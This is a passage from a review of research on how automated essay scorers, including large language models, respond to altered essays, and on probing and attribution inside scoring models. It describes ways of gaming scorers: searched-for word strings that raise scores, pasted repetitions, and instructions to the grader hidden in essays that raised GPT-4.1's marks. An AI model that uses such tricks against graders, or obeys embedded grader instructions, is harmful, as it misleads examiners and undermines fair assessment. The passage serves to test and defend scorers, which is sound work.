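In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), several of whom had also worked on *Calling Out Bluff*, asked why scorers behave like this. They studied overstability and the opposite fault, oversensitivity, in which a small change to the essay moves the score a lot. They tested SkipFlow (average QWK of 0.76 on the ASAP prompts), the memory network (0.78) and a simpler BERT scorer of their own (0.74).

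Shuffling an essay's sentences changed the scores by 10 per cent for SkipFlow, 2 per cent for the memory network and 3 per cent for BERT. About half of the scores that changed went up. SkipFlow, which was designed to capture coherence, reacted most, but a scorer that tracked coherence would not have raised half of the scores that changed. Shuffling the individual words gave similar results. Singla and colleagues conclude that the models treat an essay as a bag of words, ignoring the order of the words.

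In one demonstration, they kept only the 40 per cent of an essay's words estimated to contribute most to the score, and shuffled them. SkipFlow's score out of 30 rose from 25 to 26, the memory network's fell from 16 to 15 and BERT's rose from 4 to 5. Each score changed by only one point, although the three scores for the original essay differed by as much as 21 points.

Singla and colleagues tested a worst case by deleting the words that each scorer used least. Removing 40 per cent of the words from essays this way changed the memory network's scores by less than 1 per cent. They note that deleting about as many words without this targeting had lowered the same model's scores by 20 per cent in the earlier experiments. A student's careless omissions would be more like the untargeted deletions.

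To test for oversensitivity, they searched for short strings of words that would move the score of any essay. They started by adding "the the the" to a batch of essays. They then calculated which replacement for each word would push the predicted scores furthest in the desired direction, made the best replacements and repeated the process. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on prompt 5, by half the scale on average. Adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered 97 per cent of its scores on prompt 2, by an average of 0.3 of the scale.

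Singla and colleagues write that as few as three words could change about 99 per cent of scores in the chosen direction, but that rate is not typical of their detailed results. Those results cover three models on five prompts, and three-word strings meant to raise scores succeeded with between 41 and 100 per cent of essays, depending on the model and prompt. The average across the fifteen combinations was 68 per cent, rising to 88 per cent with twenty-word strings.

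They attribute the effect to accidents in the training data. Many of the strings contained rare words that had appeared mostly in essays with one score, such as "homesickness" in top-scoring answers to prompt 4. But not all of these links are accidental. Prompt 5 asks about the mood of a memoir, and "gratitude" is part of a reasonable answer. SkipFlow's error was to reward the word whether or not the student had used it to say anything.

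As a human check, two language-testing experts compared original and altered essays, 50 from each kind of test. They agreed completely that the score should fall in every overstability test except the one with replaced words, where they recommended a lower score in 78 per cent of cases. For the added strings, they recommended a slightly lower score. The experts were better qualified than the survey's annotators, but they saw both versions and were asked directly whether the score should change. Their answers support the direction of the expected change, but not its size under normal marking.

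Like ETS, Singla and colleagues built detectors that flag suspicious essays for a human rater, rather than repairing the scorers. One detector uses GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how improbable an essay's wording is. On three prompts it correctly classified at least 98 per cent of normal, shuffled and BABEL essays, and 80 to 83 per cent of essays with replaced words.

The researchers then asked 3 experts and 20 people like the usual test takers to try to fool a testing company's working scorer. The detectors caught an average of 92 per cent of cases involving nonsense, repetition or added strings, but only about half of those involving bad grammar or partly copied questions. The last two are hard to treat as cheating, because honest students make grammatical errors and often begin an answer by repeating part of the question.

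## Altered-essay experiments on large language models

The scorers in those experiments had learned to score from a few thousand marked essays at most. Large language models have far more knowledge of language and often score without any marked examples, so they may not have the older programs' faults. Researchers have tested this by altering essays and short responses and having newer models score them. The results depend on how a developer uses the model, and whether a result is good or bad depends on what the test is meant to measure.

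### Repeating the whole essay

Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested whether students could raise their scores by pasting in the same essay two or three times. They trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 15,528 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, which raters had scored from 1 to 6. The model reached a QWK of 0.87 on another 10,356 essays, which they then altered in several ways.

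| Alteration | Average change, all essays | Essays that raters scored 3 | Essays that raters scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay appears twice | +0.93 | +0.99 | +0.27 |
| Essay appears three times | +1.28 | +1.49 | +0.01 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Impressive but empty paragraph added | −0.05 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Blocks of text between line breaks reordered | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
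| All words in random order | −2.10 | −1.86 | −4.29 |

Nearly 80 per cent of the essays gained at least one point when their text was included twice. A testing company could easily catch this by checking for repetition, so the result is more useful as evidence of what the scorer responds to. Because a second copy adds no reasons or examples, the higher scores must come from length or something that grows with it.

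Scrambling the words lowered this model's scores a great deal, so it did not treat essays as bags of words, whereas Singla and colleagues had concluded that earlier scorers did. Reordering the blocks of text made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence that the model ignored organisation, because an essay without line breaks would not have been changed by the reordering.

Ravindran and Choi call DeBERTa a large language model, but it is much smaller than the models behind chatbots and learns from human scores instead of following written instructions. Their findings apply best to other scorers of this type, which remain common because they agree well with human raters.

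### A scorer that did not reward repetition

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested similar alterations on a scorer that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The scorer marks a situational judgment test, which measures personal and professional skills such as collaboration by asking students what they would do in a difficult situation. In one scenario, two friends leading a group project disagree about how strict the schedule should be. Walsh and Ivan both work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test.

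The language model checks each response for features of the relevant skill, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression combines these features into a score from 1 to 5. The developers trained and evaluated the system on 26,571 human-rated responses and report that it performed about as well as the raters.

Walsh and Ivan selected 545 responses for the experiments, spread fairly evenly across the score range and averaging 54 words. They report each change as an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which here is roughly the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

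| Alteration | Average score | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Response repeated in full | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Summary of the scenario added | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| Stock phrase added | 3.28 | +0.16 |
| Random errors in 5% of characters | 3.06 | −0.04 |
| Errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Errors in 35% of characters | 2.80 | −0.25 |
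| Errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Rewritten at a grade 3 reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten at a grade 13 reading level | 3.22 | +0.10 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repeating the response lowered the average score by 0.29 points, while DeBERTa's average rose by 0.93. The first scorer's design may explain much of the difference. If a response already includes a way to resolve the conflict, repeating it doesn't add a feature for the regression to count. DeBERTa had no such restriction and could learn to use length if longer essays had higher scores. But the two studies used different models, tests and lengths of text, so they don't establish that repetition generally fails to raise the scores large language models give.

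Consistent with these results, Rangel and Davalos found that language models' scores are less closely related to essay length than raters' scores are, although they did not test repetition. They also tried adding word count to the models' scores, which could allow repetition to raise scores again.

The stock phrase, a promise to handle the situation respectfully and without judging anyone, raised the average score by 0.17 points. The standard deviation fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak responses gained most. Walsh and Ivan note that the phrase has some relevant content. But a student who has memorised it may get credit for a skill without applying it to the situation. Walsh and Ivan tried only one phrase, so several together might have a larger effect.

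Instructions to the grader within an essay can also raise an LLM's scores, a weakness that older programs lacked. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 gave higher marks to essays containing such instructions in a small trial.

### Answers to the wrong question

Walsh and Ivan created off-topic responses by pairing each student's response with a question the student had not answered. This is a cleaner test than adding song lyrics to an essay, because it changes only the response's relevance and keeps its original wording, length and spelling.

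Scores fell sharply when the new question tested a different skill, but only 35 per cent of these responses got the minimum score of 1. That might be acceptable on a scale where relevance is a matter of degree, but it would be a serious failure under the SAT's rule, which gave zero to any essay on the wrong assignment.

When the new question tested the same skill, the average fell only from 3.11 to 2.38. The minimum score is 1, so the responses kept about two-thirds of their points above the minimum. A student might therefore do reasonably well by memorising one good answer about collaboration and using it for every question on that skill. Walsh and Ivan see value in a separate check that flags unusual responses, even though the scorer already penalises such responses.

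### When a scorer should ignore spelling

With errors in 30 per cent of characters, the average score fell by only 0.13 points. Scores dropped steeply only when errors reached about 40 per cent of characters. Walsh and Ivan describe text with 30 per cent errors as barely legible for a human reader. At that rate, about five in six five-letter words contain at least one error (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Because the errors were random, they were probably harder to read through than students' usual mistakes.

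This result is a success on this test because spelling, grammar and sentence structure are not part of collaboration. A student who describes a sensible compromise in misspelt words should get credit for it. But in a test of written English, a scorer that barely reacted to spelling errors in most of an essay's words would leave out part of the construct, even if it agreed well with raters on ordinary essays.

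The reading-level results are slightly less reassuring. Average scores differed by 0.33 points between the simplest and most complex rewrites, a larger effect than that of repeating the response. The simplest rewrites were also shorter, averaging 42 words, and may have lost some content. Walsh and Ivan's conclusion that the scorer largely ignores vocabulary and sentence structure holds best for moderate differences in reading level.

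Telling a language model to ignore writing style may not be enough. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to grade answers from 1 to 10 for content alone. The instructions explicitly told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or non-standard English. For each of 20 essay questions, the researchers wrote an answer in standard academic English and three altered versions. The models still lowered their scores:

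| Alteration | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Phrasing typical of non-native speakers | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |

Similar changes to mathematics and programming answers had little effect. In those subjects a model can check the answer, whereas in an essay it has to judge how well the writer argues. Slang may have made the reasoning seem weaker, or the rewriting may have actually weakened it. Jadhav and colleagues did not report human scores for the altered versions, so we cannot tell from their data which happened.

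Jadhav and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of the changes, not by the spread of the scores, so their largest effect size, 4.25, is not comparable with Walsh and Ivan's figures. Llama's drop of 1.90 points is about 21 per cent of the available range, compared with 8 per cent for the widest gap in reading level in Walsh and Ivan's test.

The disagreement could come from the newer models, the use of named features or the different tasks. A researcher could narrow down the cause by having a GPT-5 model score Walsh and Ivan's altered responses directly. Until someone does, their result is evidence for one carefully designed system, not for every scorer that uses a recent model.

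### Damaging grammar and sentence order in language tests

Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the rubrics of five English assessments and tested whether scorers respond to the features those rubrics share. They altered essays by English learners in eight ways. One set consisted of 1,100 TOEFL essays, which raters had placed in low, medium and high groups. DeBERTa and two similar models were trained on other essays in the collection, while the large language models received no scored examples.

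The table shows the average changes for DeBERTa and three of the large language models on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Alteration | DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors corrected | +0.99 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| 30% of words misspelt in half the sentences | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Subject–verb agreement errors in half the sentences | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
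| 30% of words swapped in half the sentences | −1.24 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| More complex vocabulary and sentences | +0.33 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Simpler vocabulary and sentences | −0.27 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

All four scorers responded to errors in the expected direction. Misspelling about 15 per cent of an essay's words lowered GPT-4's average score by 0.80 points. Scores fell far less in Walsh and Ivan's test, although the essays there were damaged much more heavily. A language model can therefore respond strongly to spelling in one scoring system and hardly at all in another, and each result suits the test being scored.

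The alterations in different rows do different amounts of damage, so comparing rows cannot establish whether a model is more sensitive to spelling than to verb agreement. Comparing models within a row is safer. DeBERTa reacted more than the large language models to swapped words, but much less to shuffled sentences. It agreed much better with the human scores than GPT-4 did (QWK of 0.74 versus 0.38), even though it was less responsive to one of the features in the rubric.

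It is harder to say whether the large language models reacted strongly enough, because Wang and colleagues did not have people rescore the shuffled TOEFL essays. Shuffling sentences across the essay lowered the models' scores by about 5 to 10 per cent of the score range. In the 2020 survey, people lowered their scores for shuffled essays by an average of 24 per cent, but those were different essays and some people had seen the original score.

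Llama's rise of 1.19 points for complex language may be a fault, because rarer words, like "boutique" in the earlier example, don't always improve an essay. GPT-4 may also have favoured the complex versions because a GPT-4 model wrote them. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) found that models scored their own work about 9 percentage points higher than other models did. But Llama hadn't written the complex versions and still rewarded them more than GPT-4 did, so models favouring their own work cannot be the whole explanation.

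Wang and colleagues also checked whether the alterations showed up in written feedback. GPT-4 Turbo scored and commented on 200 essays by English learners in American schools and an altered copy of each. Three trained annotators then tried to detect the alteration from the two sets of comments alone. They detected more complex language in 100 per cent of cases and misspellings in 68 per cent, but sentences shuffled across the essay in only 20 per cent. Many of the original essays were already poorly organised, and the model often commented on this in both versions. Even so, feedback that hardly changes when sentences are shuffled may not tell students whether a reorganised draft is better.

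GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now several generations old. Current models can probably detect the same alterations, but new tests are needed to measure how much their scores change in response. Even within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model raised scores for complex language about twice as much as the 8-billion-parameter model did.

### Checking the altered essays

Language models can alter essays more naturally than older software could, but the altered essays still need checking. Wang and colleagues measured length, vocabulary, sentence structure and error density before and after the rewriting. Correcting errors hardly affected the other measures. Making the language more complex changed both vocabulary and sentence structure, as intended, so the change in score cannot show which of them mattered.

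Huang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B make essays worse on one rubric criterion at a time, using the official description of weak performance as a guide. In one copy that was supposed to have only spelling and punctuation errors, the model also removed the capital letters at the start of sentences. The researchers warn that a measure meant to track grammar could pick up this change.

A lower score after a supposedly harmless alteration can also be correct. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports that replacing words with synonyms reduced the reliability of a language model's marks for short answers more than adding typing errors or extra words did. In the cases its authors examined, the substitutions had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. The model may have been right to mark those answers down, in which case the test was flawed.

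*Gumbel Machine* (2026) compares more sophisticated ways to rewrite student writing for separate criteria, including organisation and language. It measures how similar each version stays to the original, and uses a version of GPT-4.1-mini trained on each criterion as its scoring model. Such methods could supply better test essays, but a person still has to confirm that the intended quality changed, because a second automated scorer could make the same mistakes as the one being tested.

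### The missing test of false statements

No published experiment appears to have added false statements to student essays and had a large language model rescore them. Wang and colleagues did not alter content because doing so also changes the language. Older scorers have been tested this way. In one example from *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), adding a false fact raised SkipFlow's score from 24 to 25 out of 30 and left the memory network's score at 18.

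The nearest evidence comes from tests of models that judge other kinds of writing. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) made 22 kinds of alteration to answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. Some changed a name, a number or a fact, while others damaged grammar, coherence or reasoning. People checked that each intended error deserved a lower score. Unlike the battery from Kabra and colleagues, the set also included changes that should not affect the score, such as careful paraphrases. There were 516 of these.

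Five language models missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases on average. They did better when given a reference answer. Sometimes a model correctly described an error in its explanation but did not lower the score, so a good explanation does not prove that the score reflects it. In another test from the same year, *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.7 and 68.5 per cent on responses containing false information, and subtler errors were harder to detect. These models are now old, and current ones may know more facts and check them better.

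In a small test in Alexander's study, seven much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, graded a data science project and copies that each contained one planted error. They graded every version three times against a rubric with 26 criteria.

| Version | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82% | 92% | 95% |
| Wrong main result | 82% | 87% | 92% |
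| Wrong source named for the data | 83% | 90% | 93% |
| Invented data described as real | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Six of the seven models always gave zero for invented data, as the rubric required. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave full marks to every version, including the one with invented data. For the other factual errors, the average mark fell by only 2 or 3 points. Elsewhere in the study, repeated marks from one model for the same project differed by almost 4 points on average, so small changes in a single model's marks may be noise.

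The models may have detected the errors despite the small penalties, because a rubric that spreads its points over 26 criteria may allow only a small deduction for a wrong result. The models were also given the project's code and a record of whether it ran, but not the finished paper, so they may not have had the correct result to compare with the false one. One data science project is also a poor substitute for a varied set of student essays.

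ASAP 2.0 would suit such a test better because its essays draw on source texts. A researcher could give the scorer the source and two copies of an essay, one with a claim from the source reversed and one with the same claim paraphrased, and then compare the marks.

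## Evidence from inside scoring models

Altering an essay shows how its score changes, but not how the model arrives at the new score. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers study this in two main ways. They divide the score among the essay's words (attribution), or they look for a feature such as grammar in the model's internal activity (probing) and then alter that activity to see whether the score changes (steering).

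### Dividing a score among the words

A common attribution method, integrated gradients, comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). It compares an essay with a baseline, usually an empty essay. The researcher turns the essay up from nothing to full strength in small steps. At each step, the researcher measures how fast the score would rise if one word went up a little further. The average of these rates, multiplied by the word's total distance from the baseline, is the word's share of the score. In symbols,

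$$\text{share}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the scorer, $x$ is the essay as a list of numbers, $b$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full essay. Models store each word as several numbers, so a word's share is the sum of those numbers' shares.

The method works on any inputs and is easy to check with a weighted sum. Under the formula 1 + 0.3 × organisation + 0.2 × grammar, an essay with 9 for organisation and 2 for grammar scores 4.1. The score changes at a constant rate with each feature, so organisation's share is 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 and grammar's is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. These add up to 3.1, the essay's score minus the baseline's score of 1. The shares always add up to this difference.

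In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), Parekh and colleagues applied the method to SkipFlow and the memory network, two scorers that predate large language models. They ranked each essay's words by their share of the score and deleted the lowest-ranked first. On average, 31 per cent of the words were enough to keep SkipFlow's score within one point of the original, and 51.5 per cent for the memory network. When they started from an empty essay and added the highest-ranked words first, the figures were 45 and 52 per cent.

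These percentages make the scorers look slightly worse than they were. If the averages include the short-answer prompts, one point is as much as a third of the scale. On prompt 7, which has a 30-point scale, deleting 60 per cent of the words lowered 63 per cent of SkipFlow's scores, by an average of about two points. Ordinary prose can also lose some words and remain readable. Singla and colleagues print part of an essay with 40 per cent of its words deleted, and it includes the sentence "In the end patience rewards better than impatience."

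Parekh and colleagues chose the empty essay as their baseline because it should get zero. But on prompt 7, removing every word lowered the memory network's scores by an average of only 20 per cent of the scale, or 6 points, so an essay that scored 18 would keep about 12 points with no words in it. This figure is worse for the network than the one they emphasise.

The shares hardly depended on word order, changing by less than 0.002 per cent when Parekh and colleagues shuffled the sentences, which helps to explain why shuffling an essay had so little effect on these scorers. In an example from prompt 2, SkipFlow gave no credit to anything after the first 30 per cent of the essay.

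Parekh and colleagues also conclude that adding false statements raises scores, although in their printed example only SkipFlow's score rose. The score from Singla and colleagues' BERT scorer also rose by one point on the same essay. The false statement's position may explain these rises better than its falsehood. When it came first, about 70 per cent of its words ranked in the top fifth of the essay's words, compared with 30 per cent when it came last. As in the earlier experiments with false statements, the researchers did not add a matching true statement for comparison.

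In nonsense essays from the BABEL generator, the memory network gave negative shares to rare words such as "legerdemain" and positive shares to common ones such as "celebration". This counts against Perelman's charge that automated scorers reward obscure vocabulary, though the charge may hold for e-rater, which has features for word rarity and length.

### What credit to single words leaves out

The memory network's highest-ranked words included "to" and "of", which Parekh and colleagues treat as irrelevant to writing quality. They may be right, but "to" could well be getting credit for grammar, as when a learner writes "listen to music" instead of "listen music". A word's share of the credit measures how much it contributed to the score but doesn't explain why. In Singla and colleagues' BERT scorer, most of the credit went to markers that the software adds at the start and end of the text,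 which have no meaning for a reader.

Organisation and coherence are harder still to find this way because they don't belong to any single word. For example, "For these reasons" works well at the start of a conclusion but badly at the start of an essay. Parekh and colleagues added up the shares of the words in a phrase or paragraph, but they acknowledge that this is not the same as analysing it as a whole.

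Even for separate features, the division of credit depends on the method. Suppose a scorer gives each essay the lower of its marks for organisation and grammar. An essay with 1 for organisation and 3 for grammar gets 1. Integrated gradients assign the whole point to organisation, because grammar is never the lower mark as the two rise in proportion from zero. Another method, based on Shapley values from game theory, adds the features in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each feature half a point. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same arithmetic, call the choice of method "somewhat subjective". Grammar still affects the score even when its share is zero, since the score would fall to zero if the grammar mark did.

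Attribution methods often disagree in this way in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between two rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading a feature's share as the effect of changing that feature, which can be found only by changing it.

### Describing a scorer with writing features

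In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) looked for writing features instead of important words. They trained DeBERTa models to score two traits, expression and conventions, on three school writing prompts with about 12,700 responses each. They then measured 61 features of every response and trained a second, more transparent model to predict DeBERTa's scores from those features. On responses not used in its training, the second model accounted for 81 to 95 per cent of the variation in DeBERTa's scores.

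The two traits, expression and conventions, shared 75 to 90 per cent of their 20 most important features. Hemenway and Wolfe don't think this overlap is necessarily a problem, because a well-developed response often has better-controlled sentences too. They look instead at how much each feature counts. Vocabulary counted more towards expression, while clause length and sentence control counted more towards conventions.

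The results for conventions are still worrying. Features that Hemenway and Wolfe matched to the conventions rubric carried only 12 to 18 per cent of the importance among the top 15, compared with 90 to 95 per cent for expression. The leading feature in every model was "cohesion strength", which combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. Another prominent feature, "response completeness", depends only on the number of sentences, up to five. A model meant to judge grammar and punctuation may therefore be scoring partly on length.

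DeBERTa may also be responding to grammar that the 61 features miss. The grammar measures covered only some patterns of subject–verb agreement and a few punctuation faults, and only one researcher matched features to the rubric. The second model can only reproduce correlations in DeBERTa's scores, so it can't show whether DeBERTa responds to grammar. Adding agreement errors to the same responses, without changing the number of sentences, would be a fairer test of the conventions models.

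### Finding information in a model's activity

Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, examined the internal units of four scorers built on Longformer, a language model for long texts, and trained to score organisation, main idea, support and language. They found groups of units that rose and fell together from essay to essay, and checked which measurable features varied with them. Adamson worked at Turnitin, whose Revision Assistant West-Smith, Butler and Mayfield had defended without an explicit construct.

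The matches were partly as hoped. Features of discourse structure, such as whether one passage gives evidence for another, made up 41 per cent of the organisation model's matches and 23 to 36 per cent of the others'. Lists of stylistically similar words made up 26 per cent of the language model's matches and 13 to 21 per cent of the others'. But all four models also had units that tracked simple counts, especially the number of paragraphs.

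Fiacco and colleagues counted any correlation above 0.2 as a match, and one of their comparisons used only 72 essays. At that sample size, about one in eleven pairs of unrelated measures would count as a match by chance. Some matches also involved the ethnic make-up of the writers' schools, but the units were probably responding to the topic, since the researchers noticed that essays on certain prompts came only from certain schools.

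Probing is a more direct way to look for a particular piece of information. A researcher fits a simple formula, the probe, to predict something about an essay from the model's internal numbers. If the probe also works on essays it wasn't fitted to, the information is decodable from those numbers. Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Activations as Features* with six language models, some of them chat models, on the ASAP essays. The best probe predicted scores on new prompts with an average QWK of 0.654. They acknowledge that this figure is too high, because they tried every attention head (a small component of the model) and used the test essays to pick the best one.

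### Decoding a feature and using it

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, gives two reasons why a successful probe doesn't prove that a model uses the information the probe finds. The probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the target, as when it predicts grammar from essay length. Or the information may be present in the model, but later stages may not use it.

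*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both the second problem and its reverse in models that count objects in images. Late in the model, a probe could read the count from the model's representations of the objects, but replacing them with representations from another image did not change the answer. Earlier in the model, such replacements changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count.

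*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model judging statements as true or false. Removing internal features used by both the probe and the model reversed up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features used only by the probe reversed 6 per cent, and removing random ones reversed 1 per cent. Decoding grammar from an essay scorer is therefore a reason to test whether grammar affects the score, but does not show that it does.

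### Inside 25 scorers

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang and colleagues tested both what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses. They studied 25 models from 14 families, with 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters, using 75 BESTEP responses across three tasks.

For each layer of each model, Huang and colleagues fitted a probe to all but one of the responses to a task, then used it to predict the human score for the response left out. They repeated this for every response. The table shows R², the share of the variation in human scores that the probe predicted, at each model's best layer.

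| | Short answers | Emails | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 21 | 24 | 30 |
| Average words | 47 | 117 | 214 |
| Mean R² at the best layer | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Lowest and highest model | 0.01 and 0.70 | 0.41 and 0.88 | 0.61 and 0.86 |
| Models clearly above chance, out of 25 | 9 | 22 | 25 |

The models therefore contain a good deal of information about the human scores for longer responses. It isn't clear what that information is, because a probe could do well by reading length if longer essays got higher scores. Much of the information also fades before the model gives its score. Probes on the last layer typically reached about two-thirds of the best R², and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task they did worse than guessing the average score.

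Huang and colleagues then compared the directions they had found for the six rubric criteria from pairs of intact and damaged responses. Two directions have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In the emails and essays, the criteria mostly had separate directions. After a correction for noise, the similarity was −0.10 between argument relevance and grammar, 0.39 between cohesion and grammar, and 0.61 between cohesion and vocabulary. In the short answers, the criteria were not separate, and grammar and spelling had a similarity of 1.00. The damaged responses may partly explain this overlap, since spelling errors can also affect grammar.

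The effects of steering were barely selective. For every criterion except argument relevance, steering along the matching direction (for example, the grammar direction for a response with damaged grammar) raised the overall score by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points. But the matching direction raised scores by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.74 per cent of the effect. Among the seven models that agreed best with human raters, the advantage was 1.9 per cent.

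### What the 2 per cent advantage means

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have one shared mechanism that can be adjusted in several ways, rather than a separate mechanism for each criterion. The small matching advantage is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they measured only an overall score. Under the formula 1 + 0.3 × organisation + 0.2 × grammar, two extra points for grammar add 0.4 whether the essay is weak in grammar or organisation. A scorer that kept its features separate and added them up would therefore have no matching advantage. An advantage would appear only if improving a weak feature raised the score more than improving a strong one, as it does under a rule with minimum requirements.

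Their follow-up checks are more informative. When they removed the part that all the criteria in a task had in common, the remaining directions lowered scores by about 0.09 points instead of raising them, roughly the same effect as a random push. This points to a shared control, which could be a general sensitivity to damaged text, since every direction came from comparing an intact response with a worse copy. When they removed only the overlap between two criteria, however, both directions still raised scores, by 0.19 and 0.18 points more than a random push. Some of what remained may still have been common to the other criteria, but separate features that add up would also produce this result.

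A clearer test would have the model score grammar and vocabulary separately. If a push towards better grammar raised both scores equally, the two traits would share a control that affects the scores readers see.

The result is hard to extend to scorers in use because the models had no instruction training and were much smaller than the leading commercial models, and because their scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with the human scores. Chi and colleagues found that their probes worked on chat models too, but they did not steer those models, so their study doesn't show whether the result extends to them.

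The 5 to 12 pairs used for each direction also come from very little text, since all 104 damaged copies were made from 26 strong responses. Two trained raters, working separately, identified the damaged criterion in every copy, but they knew that there was only one, so their success doesn't establish that nothing else had changed. Noise in the directions probably also hid some selectivity. In the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions, the matching advantage rose to 8.3 per cent, which is still small.

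### Halo in raters and in models

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared control. The models may merge criteria that the test treats as separate, or they may reproduce the halo effect in human scoring. The responses in the study had only overall human scores, so the researchers could not compare the two explanations. The halo explanation would gain support if human raters' scores for grammar and vocabulary were as closely related as the models' directions for the two.

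Chi and colleagues' results suggest how human scores could produce such a pattern. They derived their trait directions from human trait scores on ordinary essays, and the average similarity between traits was above 0.8 on several prompts. Huang and colleagues derived theirs from deliberately damaged copies of essays, and these directions were mostly less alike in the longer tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ. But in ordinary essays, good grammar tends to come with good organisation, and raters' general impressions can strengthen the link between their scores for the two. A direction based on those scores will include both influences, even if the model could distinguish the traits in more varied essays.

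A resemblance to the halo effect in human raters would explain the fault but not excuse it. If a test reports grammar and organisation separately, an organisation score that falls when only the grammar gets worse is misleading, whether a person or a program produced it.

### Whether a scorer needs separate features inside

For a single overall score, it is enough that the score responds correctly to the features of the writing, because only the score affects test takers, not how the model represents those features internally. Representing the features separately would not be sufficient anyway, since argument relevance had no effect on the score.

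Separate trait scores require more of a model than a single score does. Each score must be able to change without the others, so some separate information has to reach the output. But a tester can still check this without looking inside the model, by making an essay worse on one trait at a time and seeing which scores change.

Nobody can test every essay. A scorer may respond correctly to the few hundred altered essays in a battery and still fail on an unusual one, like the fluent but badly misspelt French essay that a model placed two levels too low. Knowing how information about grammar reaches the score would give some assurance about untested essays. Duolingo gets part of this assurance by design, since each language-model feature can affect the score only through its own part of the construct. Probing and steering can't yet provide it for a scorer that is a single large language model.

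But they can help testers decide what to try next, as can attribution. SkipFlow makes little use of the last 70 per cent of an essay, so testers could replace the ending with nonsense. Sentence counts are prominent in Hemenway and Wolfe's conventions models, so testers could split long sentences in two, without correcting any errors, and check whether the conventions score rises.

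## How to turn a feature battery into a test of validity

An altered-essay test shows how one scorer responded to one kind of change. Whether that result matters depends on what people want to conclude from the score. A scorer that ignores sentence order measures organisation poorly, but it might still be good enough to pick out essays that need a second human reading. To use a feature battery as evidence about validity, a developer therefore has to state in advance what the scores are supposed to mean and which results would show that this interpretation is wrong.

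### From claims to results that would refute them

The usual framework is measurement theorist Michael Kane's argument-based approach, in which the developer writes out the reasoning that leads from an essay to a decision about its writer, then tests the assumption behind each step. Wilkens and colleagues explain that in 2012 Williamson, Xi and Breyer applied this approach to automated scoring and named five areas of evidence, which correspond to steps in Kane's reasoning. The last column gives an example of a result that would count against each assumption.

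| Step | Assumption | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The program's scores match those of competent raters | The program is consistently harsher than the raters |
| Explanation | The score depends on the qualities in the construct and not on others | Shuffling an essay's sentences has no effect in a test of organisation |
| Generalisation | An essay would get much the same score on another run, and its writer on another prompt | Rewording the instructions to the model changes which essays come out best |
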